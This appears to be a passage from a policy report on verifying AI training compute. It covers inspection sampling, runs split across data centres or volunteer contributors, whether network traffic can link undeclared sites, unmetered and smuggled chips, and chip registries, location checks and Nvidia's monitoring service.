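In the earlier case, a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP needs 314 H100s for a year. If one owner with 100,000 chips does all the work, 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding evidence. If ten owners with 100,000 chips each contribute about 31 chips to the run, 771 inspections at just one of them give only about a 21% chance. If the verifier carries out 771 inspections at each of the ten, the chance of finding evidence somewhere is again 90%, because a snapshot from any one of the run's chips is enough.

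Pooling therefore doesn't increase the number of inspections per owner, provided the verifier covers every owner at the same rate. But it prevents the verifier from saving effort by inspecting only suspicious companies. Shavit's figure of about 232,000 inspections a year worldwide follows from this, and is equal to about 2.3% of the 10 million chips he assumes.

The five developers whose capacity Epoch AI estimated together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If these are treated as one stock, the formula gives about 47,000 inspections a year, which would take 47 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips each. A treaty body could afford that, but if one country refused inspections, its chips would be missing from the sample and the verifier could not draw any conclusions about work done on them.

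## Runs split across sites

A single developer can also split a run across several data centres, and leading laboratories already do this for ordinary reasons. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, but the distances between the sites are not public. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a newer case in which Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States.

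The main reason to split a run across sites is electricity. The largest training runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

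### Adding up the sites

An honest total for such a run has to include every site. In this invented example, one developer trains one model at four sites, all at 40% utilisation:

| Site | Chips | Peak rate of each chip (FLOP/s) | Days in the run | Work done (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 60 | 8.3 |
| B | 3,000 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 60 | 6.2 |
| C | 3,000 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 30 | 3.1 |
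| D | 1,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 60 | 4.7 |
| **Total** | **11,000** | | | **22.3** |

No site alone reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the whole run uses more than twice that amount. The verifier needs separate figures for each site because site C joined halfway through and site D has faster chips.

Such differences may become common. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper behind Google's method, reports tests that mixed two generations of Google's AI chips in one run. In other tests, a run had four permanent groups of chips, and up to 12 more joined whenever spare capacity was available. A list of sites made on the first day of such a run would miss much of the work.

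The software that coordinates the sites can supply a second record of each site's work. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained on three supercomputers, where the software assigned blocks of training text to each site. Sites left the run four times. The software took back 1.2% of the blocks, lost none and gave none to two sites for training. A verifier could use a log of these assignments to estimate each site's compute from the tokens it trained on, then check the estimate against the site's chip records.

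Who holds these logs depends on how the run is organised. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses "distributed" for a run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for a run in which many contributors supply chips without a central coordinator. The coordinator of a distributed run can list all the sites, but in a decentralised run, possibly no one has the chip records for the whole run.

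### How distant sites train one model

*Agora* (2026), a report on training over the internet, explains that exchanging updates after every step relies on a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. Low-communication training needs much less from the network. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
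2. Each site trains its own copy on different text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites compare their new weights with the starting weights and average the changes.
4. Every site updates its copy using the average, so the copies match again, and the cycle repeats.

For M sites that each train for H steps between exchanges, the average is:

**average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over sites of (weights after H steps − starting weights)**

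The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It updates the weights by combining the average change with some momentum from earlier exchanges, which produces a much better model than adding the average directly. In later versions, sites send the model one part at a time while training continues, and Google's newest version doesn't make fast sites wait for slow ones.

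Sites send less data over a run if they share updates less often. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives figures of 671 billion weights and about 235,000 training steps for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. At four bytes per weight, one full update is 2.7 terabytes. A site that sent an update after every step would send about 630,000 terabytes over the run. A site that sent one every 500 steps would send 470 updates, or about 1,260 terabytes.

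If the number of steps stays the same, so does the total compute, and the chip formula needs no change. However, there is less traffic that a verifier could use to identify which sites worked together.

### The record so far

Most published training runs split across sites are small by the standards of leading laboratories. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) presents its model as the first with 10 billion weights trained across the globe. The run used up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a larger model, also with contributors around the world. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable chips could join over an ordinary internet connection. Its comparison models include Consilience, which was also trained over the internet.

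| Run | Date | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | Exchange between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | After about 38 minutes of training |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | No published total found | New weights sent out, attempts at tasks sent back |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | About 2.9 × 10^23 | Compressed updates after each step |
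| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | After 20 minutes of training |
| Google's four-region run | April 2026 | 12 billion | No published total found | Over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second |

The figure for Consilience comes from the usual rule of thumb, which estimates compute from the number of weights and training tokens. In May 2026, Rahman called Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo. It used about a twentieth of the EU compute threshold.

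Evidence on the quality of the resulting models is mixed. Covenant-72B performed about as well as two models of similar size from conventional clusters, but the comparison is loose because the training data differed. Google found that training on eight separate groups of chips matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. The run on three supercomputers did noticeably worse than training in one place, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 34.7 instead of 28.2.

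If splitting a run across sites lowers the model's quality, the developer needs more compute to reach the same quality, and a verifier should expect a higher total. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. At that rate, a model that takes 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train at one site would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP across eight, so splitting the run would put it over the EU threshold. Google's results suggest a smaller penalty, at least for the models it tested.

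Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At the end of 2025, these runs still used only about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Its review concludes that frontier training over the internet is probably feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade.

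Covenant-72B is much closer to a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP than to the frontier. A run would need only 21 times as much compute to reach that threshold. If compute grew twentyfold a year, this would happen by about spring 2027. But compute grew only eightfold in the 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, and at that rate it would happen around the start of 2028. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend. Volunteers have, however, already assembled computing power on the necessary scale. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The comparison is rough because its computers were doing a different kind of work.

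### Work that the other sites did

Runs with many contributors can also include computation that is never used to update the model. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants were submitting updates, but the software used updates from an average of only 16.9. It rejected some of the rest as poor or suspicious and kept the others in reserve. If every active participant did the same amount of work, the chips performed about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, of which about 4.8 × 10^23 went into the model.

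The European Commission doesn't mention rejected updates in its guidelines. These updates probably fall outside its definition for the same reason as steps lost in a crash. A verifier could leave them out if the coordinator has a log of which updates the software accepted.

In reinforcement learning, the verifier may instead undercount compute by missing the sites that only generate attempts at tasks. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2 these sites used four times as much compute as the sites that updated the weights, or 80% of the compute in the reinforcement learning phase.

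They also receive far more data than they send, because they take in new weights but return only text and scores, which are much smaller. A verifier who expects equal amounts of data in both directions could overlook them.

### Whether the exchanged data reveals the link

If a developer declares all its sites, the traffic between them helps confirm the list. Using the traffic to find undeclared sites is much harder. Seferis and Fist expect the traffic to reveal a parallel split, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, doubt that it will unless providers share data.

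Seferis and Fist rely on experiments from 2023 and 2024. These used four servers with eight chips each, trained models of 0.1 to 1 billion weights, and cut communication by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist question whether such methods will work for frontier models, and they also expect even a thousandth of the usual traffic to stand out.

Covenant-72B weakens both parts of this argument. It had 72 times as many weights as the largest model in those experiments. Its participants exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, so each sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent full updates after every step. The run was still far smaller than frontier runs, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for a model above the EU threshold.

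At that compression, an update for Covenant-72B still takes up about 2 gigabytes, and one for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take up about 18. In Google's simulation of training across eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84, but a link running at that lower rate all day moves about 9 terabytes. A provider can easily measure that much traffic, but it is difficult to tell apart from backups, transfers of training data and other ordinary traffic.

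Seferis and Fist assume that training jobs send no data outside their cluster. This no longer holds for the largest developers, which now openly train across sites. If a verifier sees traffic between two of a developer's data centres, it should check that both are on the declared list, but the traffic isn't a sign of wrongdoing.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan, who use INTELLECT-1 as their example, accept that the amount of data a cluster exchanges and the network addresses it contacts might reveal a parallel split. They doubt this would work for splits across providers, because each provider sees only one end of the connection. They too offer an argument rather than a test of detection.

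The two positions are fairly close, because Seferis and Fist's method assumes that providers share data, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan describe what happens if they don't. The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of frontier training. The article suggests that a government information-sharing programme could cover the companies that rent them out, so sharing looks manageable for large sites. It also says that laying the fibre needed between small sites would involve easily noticed construction. That argument is now weaker, because Google's four-region run needed only as much bandwidth as existing links between data centres can provide.

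Sharing would have to cover more than direct connections. Each participant in Covenant-72B uploaded its updates to cloud storage for the others to download. Google's method sends updates through a central synchroniser. In both designs, every site connects to a common service, whose logs could identify the whole group. A reporting rule should therefore count data that jobs exchange through shared storage, and apply to the companies that provide that storage.

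Small jobs are a harder problem, and Seferis and Fist concede that detection becomes more difficult if a run can consist of many of them. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, an average of no more than 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP each. Applying Seferis and Fist's ratio to the EU threshold gives a limit of 10^23 FLOP for a single job, which is more than ten times higher. The participants coordinated through a blockchain, and Lidin and colleagues could count them from this shared public ledger. Without one, a verifier would need another way to connect jobs of this size, and Seferis and Fist suggest that chips may have to attest to their work. A simulation by Rahman suggests that sites below proposed registration limits could together exceed current compute thresholds at a higher cost, although it extrapolates well beyond the scales that anyone has tested.

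### A test that could decide

Nobody has published a test of whether provider records can link the sites of a modern low-communication run. Researchers could test this on runs whose sites are already known, such as Google's four-region run, if the owners agreed to release the traffic logs. The researchers would mix these logs with records from many unrelated jobs at commercial data centres, then ask analysts to work out which sites had trained together, first with one provider's records and then with all providers' records.

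The result should include the number of false links as well as missed ones. Among 200 large jobs there are 19,900 possible pairs. A method that wrongly linked just 0.1% of unrelated pairs would therefore produce about 20 false links. An inspector could check that many, but with 10,000 smaller jobs the same error rate would produce about 50,000 false links.

If analysts found nearly all the true links and few false ones using one provider's records, Kryś, Sharma and Egan would be too pessimistic. If they succeeded only with shared records, both sides would be right about their own assumptions, and the practical question would be whether governments could require the sharing. If they failed even with shared records, that would count against Seferis and Fist. The researchers would also need to vary the size of the model and the amount of data exchanged, because success with 2024 methods would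 be weak evidence about runs that send thousands of times less data than ordinary training.

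## Chips that keep no usable records

A verifier that links every job and site correctly will still miss work done on unmetered chips, which leave no records it can use. A chip may be unmetered because its owner reports nothing, its counters are too easy to alter, or the verifier doesn't know it exists. Any work these chips do for a training run adds to the run's compute, so the sum of the records is a lower bound on the total.

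### From a single figure to a range

The size of the shortfall follows from one formula:

**recorded total = metered share × true total**

The example cluster of 10,000 chips performs 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. If 80% of that work is metered, the records add up to 1.66 × 10^25 FLOP, and if 40% is metered, they add up to 0.83 × 10^25. The recorded total falls below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP when less than about 48% of the work is metered, or fewer than about 4,820 of the chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would stay above the threshold with a tenth of its work metered, but a run of 1.1 × 10^25 would drop below it if 10% were missing.

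A verifier who knew the metered share could divide the recorded total by it and get the true total. It will rarely know the share for a particular run, and the share for the world's chips is no substitute. If 99% of all chips were metered, a run could still have taken place entirely on the other 1%. It is safer to state a range:

**recorded total ≤ true total ≤ recorded total + (unmetered chips × peak rate × utilisation × time)**

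For chips without usable records, the estimate assumes the largest number that the developer could have used. Suppose the records of a 60-day run show 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and up to 2,000 H100s are unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, each could add 2.07 × 10^21 FLOP, so the true total lies between 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP. To conclude that the run was below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for enough chips to leave fewer than about 960 missing, or fewer than about 385 if it assumed that they ran at their 16-bit peak rate.

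This limit affects every approach that starts from chip records. Providers can link only the jobs they logged, and a register covers only the chips entered in it. Random inspection is affected least, because a snapshot from one metered chip can reveal the whole run. But inspectors will find nothing if they can't sample any of the run's chips. Estimating compute from the model's size and training data avoids the problem, provided the verifier knows the model exists.

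### Where the unmetered chips are

**Chips already sold** are by far the largest group without usable records, since no chip now in use has a usage counter that would withstand tampering by a dishonest owner. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million H100-generation chips and 2.54 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, by October 2025. Even if each chip performed only as much computation as an H100 at 40% utilisation, together they could perform 8.6 × 10^28 FLOP a year, 8,600 times the EU threshold.

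Unmetered chips will wear out, and Epoch AI estimates that they probably last three to six years. But on the timetable for secure metering that Ansari cites, metered chips would become common only between mid-2032 and early 2035, even if chipmakers started work in January 2027. Every chip sold before metered ones were ready would add to the unmetered stock. The number of unmetered chips would then fall only as owners retired them, but their share of the total would soon shrink as more metered chips were sold. If the cumulative number of chips sold doubled every year, unmetered chips would make up a quarter of that number two years after the first metered ones went on sale.

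**Exempt chips** cannot be reliably counted yet, because nobody has written the rules that would define them. A regulator could still count the civilian ones by requiring owners, such as universities, to register chips that are exempt from metering. Military chips are harder to count. Barnett points out that states may hold large numbers of AI chips in sensitive sites and refuse to let anyone track them, and that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

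**Smuggled chips** leave few formal records, and the best public evidence comes from individual cases. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Epoch AI estimates prices from about $25,000 for an H100 to about $50,000 per chip for Blackwell chips in complete racks, so $2.5 billion would buy roughly 50,000 to 100,000 chips. The allegation doesn't establish how many chips arrived. If 50,000 arrived and worked together at the speed of H100s, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in six days.

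*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. A sales ledger would still have listed those chips in Malaysia. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports a US criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

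A compute threshold is a fixed amount, and Barnett argues that a large enough number of untracked chips can undermine a limit even when nearly all other chips are easy to track. This could happen even if Nvidia is right that known diversion is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has.

**Consumer graphics cards** can also train models. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) lists the RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the products that came under US export controls that year. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its counts, although it notes that some AI practitioners use them. Nvidia's revenue gives only a very loose limit on how many it sold. Data centre products brought in $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025, more than 80% of its revenue, leaving less than $29 billion for everything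 else. If all of that came from $1,000 cards, Nvidia sold up to 29 million of them. The cards are less of a concern because they have little memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, enough to train a model of about 1.5 billion weights at the usual 16 bytes per weight, so a large model would have to be spread over very many cards with slow connections.

**Chips from firms outside the scheme** would provide no usage records, so a system that relied on American chipmakers would miss chips from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts' estimates of its chip volume. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Even if each chip did only a tenth of an H100's work, 2 million of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours.

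### Checking the gap against sales and ownership

Sales data give the verifier an independent figure for how many chips ought to be reporting:

**unaccounted chips = chips sold − chips retired − chips that report**

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's reported AI computing revenue among chip models, then dividing each model's share by an estimated price. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's Blackwell figure is about 15% lower than Nvidia's, but its combined total of 6.84 million is only 2% lower.

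That agreement is excellent for most purposes, but the difference is about 160,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in less than two days. Epoch AI is also more confident in its estimates for Nvidia than for any other firm. In its *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower end. For a stock of 7 million chips, such an interval would run from about 4.7 to 10.5 million. If the verifier received records from 6.5 million chips, it couldn't tell whether no chips were missing or 4 million were.

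A verifier can therefore use public sales estimates to detect that a claim of complete metering is far from true, but not to confirm that a gap is small. To confirm that, the verifier would need the manufacturers' own ledgers, with a serial number for every chip. It would also have to allow for installation delays and scrapping, which both make the gap look larger than it is. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered, though some are installed later, and doesn't explicitly subtract retired ones.

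Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides the stock of AI chips among major companies and groups of customers, which could show who reports fewer chips than they own. But it doesn't show who uses the chips, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. If a cloud company owned 500,000 chips and only 450,000 reported usage, inspectors would know which company to visit, but not which developer, if any, had used the other 50,000.

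### Registries, location checks and monitoring software

Governments and chipmakers now have several ways to keep track of chips, most of which concern where a chip is.

| Remedy | State in early December 2026 | Reports location? | Reports work done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of individual chips | Proposed | Only as declared | No |
| Timed location check | Demonstrated | Yes, roughly | No |
| US Chip Security Act | Close to passing | Yes, for exported chips | No |
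| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In use on over 100,000 chips | Yes | Partly |

A registry gives each chip an identity and tracks it from the factory to its destruction. Ansari rates this as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no new research. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, so registration has to start in only a few places. Barnett likewise considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. A registry can supply the number of unmetered chips, which the verifier needs for the upper end of the range, though it can't measure the work those chips did.

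A timed location check tests whether a chip is near where its owner says it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

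The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips exported from the United States. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or timed checks. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

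The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

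The Chip Security Act would do little for a verifier who wants a run's total compute. It wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, and a chip's location doesn't show how much computing it has done. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a version under which the Commerce Department would only study workload verification, within a year of enactment. The department could then require additional security measures within another two years. Even if it chose workload verification, chips might not have to support it until about 2030.

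Of the four remedies, only Nvidia's monitoring software reports anything about how chips are used. A small program on each server sends data on utilisation, power, memory bandwidth and faults to Nvidia's cloud service, but Nvidia doesn't list a count of operations among these data. A verifier could make a rough estimate from the power and utilisation readings and the chip's peak rate, if it established what "utilisation" measures. The software can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but only on Blackwell and later chips, not on the 4.3 million older ones.

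Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service began as an option for data centre operators. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require the service for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. The service then covered 100,000 chips, about 1.4% of the 7 million that Nvidia said it had shipped by October 2025. The requirement should raise that share, but its stated purpose is to verify the identity and location of chips for export audits. A regulator who wanted usage data would need a separate right to obtain them.

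### Whether small gaps matter for large runs

Supporters of metering can reply that small gaps hardly matter because the largest runs need so many chips. This is right for a run that the developer has declared. If 1% of the chips failed to report, the total would be 1% too low, which is a small error when honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

It is less convincing for an undeclared run. The table shows how many H100s would complete a run in 100 days at 40% utilisation, and compares that number with 70,000 chips, which is a 1% gap in a stock of 7 million. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip, doubled to allow for cooling and other equipment, as Epoch AI suggests.

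| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Share of the stock | Runs that fit in a 1% gap | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.04% | 24 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 0.4% | 2 | 41 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 289,000 | 4.1% | None | 405 megawatts |

The reply therefore holds at 10^27 FLOP, where the chips alone would exceed the gap and the site would draw as much power as a large town, but not at either legal threshold. Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, so the actual chip counts would be even lower.

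A 1% gap is dangerous only if enough of the missing chips can work on the same model. If 1,000 unconnected owners each held 70 of the missing H100s, one owner's chips would need more than 11 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Low-communication training makes it easier to combine chips in different places, but so far only at a twentieth of the EU threshold. A verifier with limited resources should therefore look first for missing chips that could be in one place, such as a large order that never appeared at its declared destination.
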